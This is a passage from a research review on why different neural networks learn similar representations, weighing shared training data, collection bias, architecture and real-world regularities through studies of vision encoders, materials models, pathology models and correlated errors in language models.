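The correction worked less well in deeper layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether networks trained on two different image collections resembled each other more than random networks did. At the fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA detected every such pair, while ordinary CKA detected at most 28%. From the fifth block onwards, corrected CKA detected at most 4%. The deeper representations may really differ, because the collections contain different classes of object. Or input similarity may affect deep layers in ways that subtracting a multiple of one table can't remove.

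Subtracting pixel similarity can also remove real agreement. Images of zebras have similar pixels because zebras have stripes, so the subtraction removes some of what two models have correctly learned about zebras.

### The study of 14 vision encoders

In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (June 2026), Radwan tried to rule out several of these explanations at once. The paper reports that vision encoders with different designs and objectives share a 16-dimensional structure. The paper's main score is 0.679, compared with 0.263 for raw pixels and 0.19 for 16 random directions.

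Radwan's 0.679 measures agreement between kinds of image, not between encoders. He ran images through five encoders and joined their activations into one list of 5,888 numbers per image. He then found the 16 main directions of variation separately for photographs, CT scans, satellite images and microscope images. To compare two of these domains, he described the same images using each domain's 16 directions and computed CKA between the two descriptions. The median over the six pairs of domains was 0.679. All five encoders contribute to both sides of every comparison, and a single encoder could also score highly on this test.

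The paper describes the 16 directions as the same across domains, but a direct comparison found that only 4.5% of the 16-dimensional spaces coincided.

A separate experiment did compare encoders, and twelve of them had an average CKA of 0.865 on 13,394 images after permutation calibration. The other two, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored 0.116 with each other. Because both models were trained, that score isn't an untrained baseline, and it comes from only one pair. The test images came from only ten easily distinguished categories. If every encoder put each category in its own tight, equally spaced cluster, CKA would be close to 1 even if the encoders agreed on nothing within a category.

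Radwan compared trained models with untrained ones. For language models, the median score was 0.041 between trained and untrained models and 0.907 between trained models. This is evidence against the idea that input similarity simply carries over into the models' features. But the study did not compare untrained models with each other, so it doesn't show how much they would agree on the same inputs.

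Sentence length might also explain the language result. Cárdenas Piepereit found that the first token in some trained models has an enormous activation that hardly depends on the text, and excluded that token before averaging. Radwan averaged over tokens but doesn't mention excluding the first one. If the first token's activation is F and a sentence has T tokens, the average includes F/T, which is larger for short sentences. The agreement between trained models could then mainly reflect sentence length, and untrained models without the large activation would not show this agreement. Radwan's finding that one direction dominates the agreement between language models fits this explanation. Removing the first token or subtracting similarity in length would test it.

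Radwan's controls make chance and simple pixel statistics unlikely explanations, but they do not show that different architectures learned the same 16-dimensional structure. To show this, the study would need to build the structure separately for each encoder and repeat the procedure with untrained copies.

### Controls in order of cost

1. Raw-input baseline. Replace one model with the raw inputs and compute the same score. For text, the inputs could be word counts or sentence lengths. This needs no training. If the raw inputs agree with model A as well as model B does, the agreement gives no reason to think that B learned anything A did.
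2. Untrained copies. Give both architectures new random weights and rerun the whole comparison, including the comparison of trained with untrained models. Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, because the scale of the weights can affect the result. Comparing whole spaces takes only one more pass through the inputs, but comparing features also requires new SAEs.
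3. Trained models on scrambled data. Put the words of each sentence in random order, or shuffle the patches of each image, and compare the trained models again. Agreement that survives can't depend on word order or the layout of the image. For a fair comparison of features, the researcher should train new SAEs on the scrambled inputs. Retraining the models themselves on scrambled data would be a stricter test, but it could cost as much as the original training.
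4. A second extraction method. Mahner and colleagues did not use SAEs. They factorised each model's table of similarities between 22,248 images into 50 lists of non-negative numbers, with five random starts for each setting they tried. Failure to confirm an SAE feature this way is only weak evidence against it, because non-negative factorisation can't recover features stored in superposition.

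## Shared training data as the explanation of agreement

Untrained copies show how much two architectures agree before they learn anything, but they can't show why trained models agree. Trained models may agree because they learned from the same data. Suppose a transformer and a convolutional network both train on photographs in which boats always appear on water. Each can reduce its errors by treating water as a sign of a boat, so the shared photographs may lead both to develop a "boat" feature that also responds to empty lakes.

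### Four ways to share data

Models share data most directly when they train on the same examples, as Pythia and Mamba did with the Pile. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compares 35 vision models that all learned from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. The study used a single dataset so that differences in data couldn't affect its comparison of architectures and objectives. This is a sensible way to study architecture, but all 35 models could have learned the same mistakes from ImageNet.

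Models can also learn from different samples of the same sources. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi as models trained on subsets of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Two subsets may share few pages and still repeat the same misconception, because websites copy from each other.

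Even datasets from unrelated sources can have the same collection bias when people gather examples in similar ways. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) gives examples from ImageNet, where many photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show anglers holding up their catch, and many photographs of white sharks show the cages that protect divers. The classifier in the study had learned to treat fingers as a sign of tench and cages as a sign of sharks. Text collections are biased too. The Mozilla Foundation points out that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web, because it favours pages on frequently linked domains and is strongly skewed towards English.

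In general, how common something is in a dataset depends on two factors:

share in the dataset ∝ share in the world × chance that someone records it

Suppose anglers are holding 1,000 out of 100,000 tench. People photograph one in ten of the held fish and one in a thousand of the rest, which produces 100 photographs with hands and 99 without. Another group of anglers with the same habits would produce the same proportions, even if the two collections shared no photographs.

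Finally, one model may learn from another's output, a method known as distillation. The second model can then acquire the first one's errors without seeing the data behind them. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* measures how much this raises similarity. Its main score first rotates one model's space onto the other's, then checks whether the step from one input to another points in the same direction in both:

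cos( aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ )

Researchers trained an image classifier to reproduce the similarities that CLIP assigns to pairs of images. After ten passes through the training images, the score comparing the two models' deep-layer activations had risen from 0.48 to 0.74. Both models had the same architecture, but this kind of distillation also works between different architectures.

In all four cases, both models learn the regularity because training rewards whatever reduces error on the examples, whether or not it holds elsewhere. Architecture affects how easily a network learns a regularity, but quite different architectures can learn the simple ones.

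Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) showed this for watermarks in *Mark My Words*. They tested 18 convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained on ImageNet. Some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and earlier work had found that networks associate these with the class "carton". Bykov and colleagues took 998 photographs, printed seven random characters on a copy of each, and measured how well each class's output distinguished the copies from the originals.

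Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits mainly affected classes naturally connected with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a stronger effect, which appeared in classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Nearly all the networks had outputs sensitive to Chinese characters, including 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 class outputs. Finding this watermark feature in several architectures would rule out an accident of any one design, but the feature would still be a quirk of ImageNet.

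Shared shortcuts can be harder to see than watermarks. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that both convolutional networks and transformers learn to recognise some classes from a small set of spatial frequencies, which are patterns at particular levels of detail in an image.

### Varying the overlap

Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared data directly. They trained pairs of models on two datasets of equal size and varied the fraction of examples the datasets shared from 0 to 1. The models were ResNet-18 (a convolutional image classifier), a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) and small language models. For each setting, they trained ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models.

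In nearly every test, CKA rose with the overlap in training data. This held both for inputs that resembled the training data and for unfamiliar ones, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained to classify animals and vehicles. There were a few exceptions among the autoencoders, which Li and colleagues attribute to those networks' small capacity.

A second experiment kept the images the same and varied how much the two networks' tasks overlapped. Each image combined a shape, a digit and a colour. At the lowest overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each network learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest, both learned all three. CKA again rose with overlap, so agreement depends on the training task as well as the data.

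In a third experiment, the two datasets shared some classes, so the overlap in task and data increased together. CKA usually rose here too, but for two of the image collections it fell when the researchers tested on images similar to the training data.

Li and colleagues summarised the results with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score.

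| What overlapped | Mutual information with CKA | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.360 | Classifiers, autoencoders, language models |
| Task | 0.566 | ResNet-18 on one artificial dataset |
| Both | 0.747 | Classifiers, autoencoders, language models |

These figures don't show that a shared task matters more than shared data. Mutual information measures how predictable CKA is from the overlap, not how much CKA changes. If CKA rose from 0.80 to 0.82 with no noise, mutual information would be high, while a larger but noisier rise could give a lower value. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a steady fall in CKA from a steady rise. And the task figure comes from one type of network on one dataset with three levels of overlap, so it isn't directly comparable with the data figure.

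Two training sets that share no images are still not independent if they come from the same collection. For example, 90 of the 1,300 training images for the class "granny smith" in ImageNet contain a watermark. If a researcher split the class at random into two halves, each half would have about 45 watermarked images, and networks trained on either half could learn to detect the watermark.

Li and colleagues used the same architecture for both models in each pair to avoid a confounding variable. Their results therefore can't show how much shared data contributes to agreement between a transformer and a convolutional network. The models were also small, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is unknown.

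Two studies from 2026 vary both architecture and training data. Mahner and colleagues gave each of their vision models a universality score, which averages how consistently the model's dimensions recurred in the others. Among 64 models trained on ImageNet-1k, architecture had no statistically significant effect on this score. The scores of seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different web-scale training datasets varied less than those of seven models drawn at random. A much narrower dataset did make a difference. In a separate group of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.

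Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither architecture nor training data accounts for universality. But a model's average agreement with every other model can hide which models it agrees with. Suppose half the models in a large collection were trained on one dataset and half on another. If agreement is 0.40 within each half and 0.04 between them, every model has an average of about 0.22. The averages would not differ by dataset, even though the dataset explained almost all of the agreement. To test whether shared data explains agreement, researchers need to compare pairs of models trained on the same data with pairs trained on different data.

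Cárdenas Piepereit compared pairs of models, but used only four language models. CKA at the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three that predict the next token, and 0.01 to 0.11 between any of these and FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions. By this measure, architecture predicted agreement better than data source did, although neighbour overlap was inconclusive. The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture because FLAN-T5 was the only model of its kind and also had a different training objective.

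In the same study, related words formed clusters in the activations, but in three of the four models, synonyms with different spellings did not cluster reliably at the middle layers. Cárdenas Piepereit takes this as a sign that the clusters reflect which words occur together in the training text more than what the words mean.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

Chemistry and materials science offer a natural experiment, because researchers there have trained several architectures on several well-documented datasets. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models. Many predict energies and forces from the 3D positions of atoms. Others read molecules written as strings of characters, or work with protein sequences and structures. The list is less diverse than it looks, because it counts three general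 language models three times each, once per prompt, and many other entries are variants of a few designs. One of the language models is a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek R1.

The researchers took samples of up to 50,000 structures from each of five datasets and recorded each model's last hidden layer. Their main score was a version of CKA that counts a pair of inputs only if they are near neighbours in both models. They also used a global score based on all distances, and information imbalance, which shows how well one model's neighbours predict another's:

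Δ(A→B) = (2 / N) × average rank in B of each input's nearest neighbour in A

With N inputs, Δ is close to 0 if each input's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest in B. If the models are unrelated, that neighbour's average rank in B is about N/2 and Δ is about 1.

Edamadaka and colleagues found agreement between the representations of small molecules in models that read strings and those in models that use 3D positions. This agreement was weaker than between models of the same kind, but stronger than the highest values reported between language and vision models. Agreement between protein sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice as strong as in the best of these pairs. They also found that the better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representations agreed with those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. They interpret this as convergence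 on "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

Shared training data could produce part of this trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset also used to train UMA. Other models trained on OMat24 would therefore tend to predict these energies more accurately and be more similar to UMA, even if accuracy had no effect on similarity. But shared data can't explain the whole trend, because agreement with UMA also increased with size and accuracy among variants of one design that were all trained on the same data.

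Comparing familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more informative. Most of the models that use 3D positions had trained on materials like those in OMat24, but not on the large molecules in the OMol25 dataset.

| | Familiar materials (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Models group mainly by | Training data | Architecture |
| Weaker models | Capture different information | Capture nearly the same, incomplete information |
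| Agreement about near neighbours | Higher | Lower |
| Agreement about overall arrangement | Lower | Higher |

In one comparison on familiar inputs, sharing training data made models more alike than sharing an architecture did. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 resembled an Equiformer V2 model trained on OMat24 more closely than it resembled an eSEN model trained on MPTraj, another materials dataset.

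Nearly all the models made large errors on unfamiliar molecules, yet their overall arrangements of these molecules were more alike than their arrangements of the materials. Models can agree because they fail to capture the same information. If two models encode only the size of a large molecule and not its structure, they will arrange molecules in much the same way. High agreement on unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the models have learned anything general.

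This result also means that the choice of test inputs can change the apparent cause of agreement. A researcher who tested only the materials might conclude that data matters most, while one who tested only the molecules might conclude that architecture does, so it is safer to report results for both.

The MACE-OFF models don't fit the trend towards convergence. They predicted the energies of small molecules well but agreed only weakly with other accurate models. They were trained on small organic molecules, and their representations were far from those of MACE-MP, which has a very similar architecture but was trained on materials. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. In support, they note that a model from the Orb V3 family did much better on a more varied benchmark. But MACE-OFF's weak agreement with the other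 models would also be expected if their agreement with each other depended on similar training data.

The energies in the other models' training data were calculated, not measured in a laboratory, and most of the materials models learned from energies calculated with versions of the same approximation, PBE. A systematic error in PBE could therefore appear in both OMat24 and MPTraj, even though they are separate datasets. MACE-OFF learned from a different type of calculation. The string models did not learn from calculated energies, so their agreement with the 3D models can't come from errors in PBE. Some of that agreement could come from simple properties such as the number of atoms.

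### Independence at scale

The largest language and vision models offer fewer opportunities for such comparisons. *Displacement Geometry* admits that "complete independence of training data is unattainable" at their scale. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping web text, and so do many vision models trained on captioned images. The paper compares 44 models, and reports these average displacement scores for individual inputs and for concepts, where a concept is the average of many examples:

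| Pairs of models | Individual inputs | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Language with language | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Vision with vision | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Vision with language | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The paper offers three reasons to think that shared data doesn't fully explain these scores. The first is that vision and language models agree even though one kind learns from images and the other from text, so identical examples are an unlikely cause. DINO, which learned from images alone, agreed with Llama about as much (0.306) as CLIP did (0.311), so CLIP's training on captions isn't the cause either. But people make both the photographs and the texts, so the two kinds of model can agree about surfers on sunny beaches without sharing any examples, as with dragons.

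The second reason is that agreement remains between models with very different capabilities and data. Llama3-8B and the much smaller Bloomz-560M scored 0.61, but a difference in size doesn't make their training texts independent. The score of 0.38 between CLIP and a masked autoencoder is better evidence because CLIP learned from captioned web images and the autoencoder from ImageNet, although ImageNet's photographs also come from the web. That score is below the vision average of 0.45, but the two models also differ in size and objective, so the drop can't be attributed to data.

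Third, untrained models scored close to zero. This is good evidence that architecture alone doesn't cause the agreement, but it doesn't show whether shared data does, because untrained models haven't learned from any data.

Together, these results make it unlikely that identical examples account for all of the agreement. They provide much less evidence about collection bias. The paper leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world.

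### Data as samples of the world

Supporters of the convergence view can reply that shared data isn't necessarily a problem. Photographs, texts and measurements are samples of the world, so models that learn from the same samples can learn the same truths. If two models learn from the same videos that unsupported objects fall, the shared source is no reason to doubt that they do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the Platonic picture to the brain, treating brain activity as another projection of the reality behind images and text.

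Most regularities in a large dataset are probably real in some sense, which is a serious objection to treating all agreement from shared data as false. Larger and more varied datasets should also reduce errors specific to one source, because the other sources will contradict them.

Brain recordings can test the convergence view, since animals don't learn to see from web photographs. Mahner and colleagues compared their vision models with recordings from two macaques, taken in a brain area that helps recognise objects. Models with higher universality scores predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74. When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted the recordings better.

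The results for people were similar. Volunteers saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of their choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Universality also increased in eight of nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements.

The macaque results would be hard to explain by shared training data alone. The human results are less independent, because people also took the photographs and wrote the labels that many of the models learned from. The universal half's advantage is also fairly small, at five percentage points. The tests used photographs of everyday objects, so they provide little evidence about features in other domains, such as medicine or gene expression.

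### A regularity in every corpus

More data corrects an error only if some of the data contradicts it. Models of tissue slides can learn a misleading pattern that is present in every corpus. Hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, so each slide carries a real signature of the medical centre that prepared it. If one hospital contributes mostly lung cancers and another mostly breast cancers, a model can guess the cancer from the staining rather than from signs of the disease.

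*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten public models and found that all of them strongly represent the medical centre each slide came from. The centre could be predicted from the activations more accurately than the tissue source or cancer type. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with slides of another cancer from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of the ten models.

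*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later evaluation of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), which partly supports the expectation that more data reduces such errors. But correcting both the slide colours and the resulting activations did not remove the loss of accuracy between centres.

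The problem still existed in July 2026, when *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models on three benchmarks and proposed a new way to measure it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by training ten existing models further.

Several consensus features in these models probably respond to a centre's staining or scanner. Such features could recur across architectures and separate collections of slides, so they would count as robust by the usual argument. Yet they could badly mislead a doctor who used them to identify a cancer.

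Language models from rival companies also seem to agree on "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports a likely origin in a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" appeared in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call the phrase a "digital fossil". The AI Incident Database adds that a translation error between Farsi and English later reinforced it, and that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 may all reproduce it, possibly because it was in Common Crawl.

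### Designs that separate data from architecture

#### A two-by-two comparison

To separate data from architecture, a researcher can train two architectures, A and B, on two datasets, 1 and 2. This gives four models: A1, A2, B1 and B2. Let s be the similarity between two models. The effects are then

data effect = average of s(A1, B1) and s(A2, B2) − average of s(A1, B2) and s(A2, B1)

architecture effect = average of s(A1, A2) and s(B1, B2) − average of s(A1, B2) and s(A2, B1)

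Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and data, new seed | 0.80 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.70 |
| Same architecture, different data | 0.50 |
| Different architecture and data | 0.45 |

Agreement between architectures is 0.70 when they are trained on the same dataset and 0.45 when the data differs too, so the data effect is 0.25. The architecture effect is 0.05. A study that compared architectures on a single dataset would report only the 0.70, and readers might take all of it as evidence of robustness.

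If shared training data explains the agreement, models trained on the same dataset should agree more than models trained on different ones. If shared design explains it, models with the same architecture should agree more. A regularity in the world should produce agreement in all the pairs, but so should a collection bias present in both datasets. The remaining agreement of 0.45 therefore isn't necessarily evidence about the world.

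The same design works for individual features. A feature that appears in A1 and B1 but not in A2 or B2 probably comes from dataset 1. Because a sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that the model has, the researcher should train several autoencoders on each model before concluding that the feature is absent. The two datasets should also be similar in size, or a difference in the amount of training could be mistaken for a difference in content.

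Edamadaka and colleagues' models come close to this design, because eSEN and Equiformer V2 each have versions trained on OMat24 and on MPTraj. But the energies in the two datasets come from different versions of PBE, so the effect of changing the dataset also includes that difference.

#### Disjoint corpora and other instruments

Training data can differ in several ways, and each kind of change can rule out a different cause of the agreement. The table shows what should happen to the agreement between two models if one of them learns from new data.

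| Cause of the agreement | New examples from the same sources | New sources, same way of collecting | New instrument or population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical examples | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Same sources | Remains | Falls | Falls |
| Same collection bias | Remains | Remains | Falls |
| Shared architecture | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Regularity in the world | Remains | Remains | Remains |

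For tench, new examples could be other photographs from the same website, and new sources could be photographs by anglers in a different country. An underwater camera would be a new instrument, and it would show the fish without hands holding it. To separate the last two rows, the researcher also has to change the architecture.

Agreement can fall even when the feature is real, because a biological pattern may exist in one population and not in another, or the new instrument may be too crude to record it. Agreement that persists with a new instrument is easier to interpret, provided the two instruments don't have the same flaw.

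Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers may have to change the test inputs instead. In pathology, for instance, they could scan the same slides on two machines. If a shared feature changes between the scans, it responds at least partly to the scanner. Researchers can also use the PathoROB benchmark to check whether a feature follows the biological class or the medical centre. The benchmark covers 28 classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*.

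#### A planted false regularity

Researchers can also add a spurious correlation to the training data and see which models learn it. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) put a watermark on every training image of the digit 6 and trained five convolutional networks from different seeds. One test set kept the watermark on every 6, while the other had it on 20% of images across all ten digits, so it no longer indicated the digit. A network that relies on the watermark should do well on the first test set and worse on the second.

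Real regularities are rarely so perfect. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) used a less reliable signal in chest X-rays. It assigned a symbol to each of five diagnostic labels, then marked 81% of the training images with the symbols for their correct labels, marked 9% with the symbols for incorrect labels, and left 10% unmarked. In one test set, each label's symbol appeared on the images with that label, and in another, it appeared on the images without it.

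A researcher could adapt this method to consensus features by training two architectures on data with the planted signal and two more on clean data, then looking for a matching feature. If the feature comes from the data, it should appear only in the models trained on the signal. If it also appears in the models trained on clean data, it must have another cause, such as a general tendency to detect symbols.

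Planted signals also provide a set of features known to be artefacts, which the Bayesian example lacked. Suppose a researcher plants many false signals and finds features for 100 of them in model A. If 70 of these also appear in model B, then c, the chance that an artefact recurs, is about 0.7 for signals of that kind. This estimate may not apply to real errors, which may be more complicated than watermarks and harder to learn.

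#### A provenance audit

A provenance audit traces a feature to its sources in the training data. The researcher finds the training examples that activate the feature most strongly, identifies where they came from, and counts the independent origins. Twenty papers that repeat a phrase from one badly scanned article count as one origin. The examples should lead back to a few sources if the feature comes from copied text, and to records that people made separately and by different methods if it reflects a regularity in the world. The researcher should also check whether either model learned from the other's output, because a search of the original data alone would miss this.

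An audit requires access to the training data, so it is practical for models trained on public collections such as the Pile. But OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data, as Snoswell and colleagues note in the version of their article reposted by Information for Practice. They add that copyright takedowns have obstructed attempts to reconstruct some of these datasets. For such models, an audit may find a common source in public data, but it can't rule one out.

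## Whether shared features are correct and used by the models

Two models can learn the same incorrect feature from their data. They can also share a feature that has no effect on their answers. Tracing a feature to its sources doesn't show whether it is correct or whether the models use it, so researchers need separate tests for each.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Answers are easier to check than features because benchmarks have answer keys. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses responses from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. On Helm the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face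 it was 42%, compared with 13%.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the wrong answers, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 54% of the time. Tempting options could explain much of the 60% agreement, but that would not make the answers the models agree on any more trustworthy.

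Suppose models A and B are each right 70% of the time, and B is wrong on half the questions that A gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, B's agreement raises confidence in A's answer from 70% to 86%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, it would raise confidence to 94%.

Changing the architecture removes only a little of this shared error. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a typical pair of models with different developers and different base architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing an architecture added about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer added about 7. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, the regression predicts 74% agreement for two models that are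 each one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models were independent, given their accuracies. For two models that are 70% accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. Among 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy. CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not explain the trend.

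Goel and colleagues also compared a Mamba model from the Falcon family with transformers:

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba with Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer with Llama / Mistral | 0.042 / 0.024 | 0.173 / 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba with Llama / Mistral | 0.017 / 0.011 | 0.067 / 0.058 |

They suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. This fits the base models, where the two Falcon models are the most alike despite their different designs, but not the instruction-tuned models, where the transformers from different developers are the most alike. The researchers also chose Llama and Mistral models close to Mamba in accuracy but did not apply this condition to the Falcon transformer, so accuracy could account for some of the differences.

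Newer models show the same pattern. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. Some wrong answers are more popular than others, so for each pair of models they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. They measured how similar two models are by how much better a program compresses their open-ended answers together than separately. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. The baseline assumes that models err on questions independently, so some of the excess may only mean that the same questions are hard for all the models.

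Correlated errors reduce the number of independent opinions in a group. If n models have errors with an average correlation r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.44 among six leading models that judged other models' answers, which makes the six worth about 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between leading and open-weight judges was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.

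*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but some of this may come from the unpredictability of the events rather than from shared misconceptions. For example, two people who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by asking 15 models to estimate quantities with fixed answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with measures less sensitive to extreme values, and errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families.

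These studies compare models' answers, and two models can reach the same wrong answer through different features. The studies still show that models can agree widely and be wrong, even when their developers and architectures differ.

### Image features that depend on the training objective

An adversarial example made to fool one image network often fools others, including some with different architectures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that photographs contain faint patterns that look like noise to people but predict the label, and that an attack works by adding the pattern of a wrong class. They proposed that the same attack fools different networks because those networks learn the same patterns.

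They called these patterns non-robust features. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the dataset is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Ilyas and colleagues built training images that contained little besides such features, to show that the features are useful. For each one, they adjusted an unrelated image until an ordinary classifier gave it nearly the same internal activation as a real photograph. New classifiers trained on these images did well on ordinary photographs. People can't see these features, and a tiny change to the image can reverse them, but they would still count as robust under the usual argument because they recur across architectures and reflect the data.

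Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the features remain useful under other training objectives. Besides learning from labels, they tried matching altered copies of the same photograph, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained a network on each set of images, fitted a simple classifier to its activations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original photographs. Two of the objectives gave these results on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs:

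| Training objective | Images with robust features | Images with non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Removing noise | 0.86 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, another image collection, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues then found that adversarial examples transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 when all three had learned from labels. The examples transferred poorly between two ResNet-50 networks when one had learned from labels and the other by matching altered copies of the same image. A researcher who varied only the architecture would have found the non-robust features in every network and missed that they depended on learning from labels.

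All three architectures were convolutional, so a transformer might have given a different result. The word "real" in the paper's title depends on its definition of a truly useful feature as one that works under several objectives. Non-robust features predict the labels of new photographs, so they are a real regularity of the dataset, but a false regularity can survive a change of objective. For example, the fingers holding a tench are large and visible, so a network could learn them under any of the four objectives.

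### The same outputs from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that what a network represents and what it computes can vary separately. They studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are W₁x. As with word embeddings, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden activations to QW₁x but leaves every output the same. Braun and colleagues used this to arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task.

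In the earlier example of four photographs, stretching model A's vertical axis tenfold lowered CKA to 0.51. But if the next layer divides that axis by ten, the stretched copy gives the same outputs as the original. Two networks could also both have model A's original arrangement, with a CKA of 1, but use different parts of it. One might use only the horizontal axis, which separates animals from vehicles, while the other uses only the vertical axis, which groups the cat with the car.

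This freedom largely disappears if the network must also keep its hidden activations and output weights as small as possible. The training data then determine the whole table of similarities between inputs, so two such networks trained on the same task must have the same table. These networks are also the least sensitive to random noise in their weights. Requiring a network to perform well on new data or resist noisy inputs does not fix the table in this way. Many training methods favour small weights, so trained networks may be closer to this case than to the elephant example. The proof shows that a network's function and its similarities between inputs can vary independently, but not how often they do so in practice.

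Braun and colleagues also modified a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. In one change, they added neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These neurons respond to inputs but can't affect the output. If two models had the same such neuron, a researcher could match it perfectly by its activations and so identify a consensus feature that neither model uses.

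### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang also tested whether similar representations go with similar reasoning, using their 800 problems on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They added two larger models to the original 14, so the full set ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and sorted the problems by how many of the original 14 solved them.

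| | Hard: 0–4 models correct | Easy: 10–14 models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 201 | 224 |
| CKA | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 5 | 0.645 | 0.584 |
| CKA, mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

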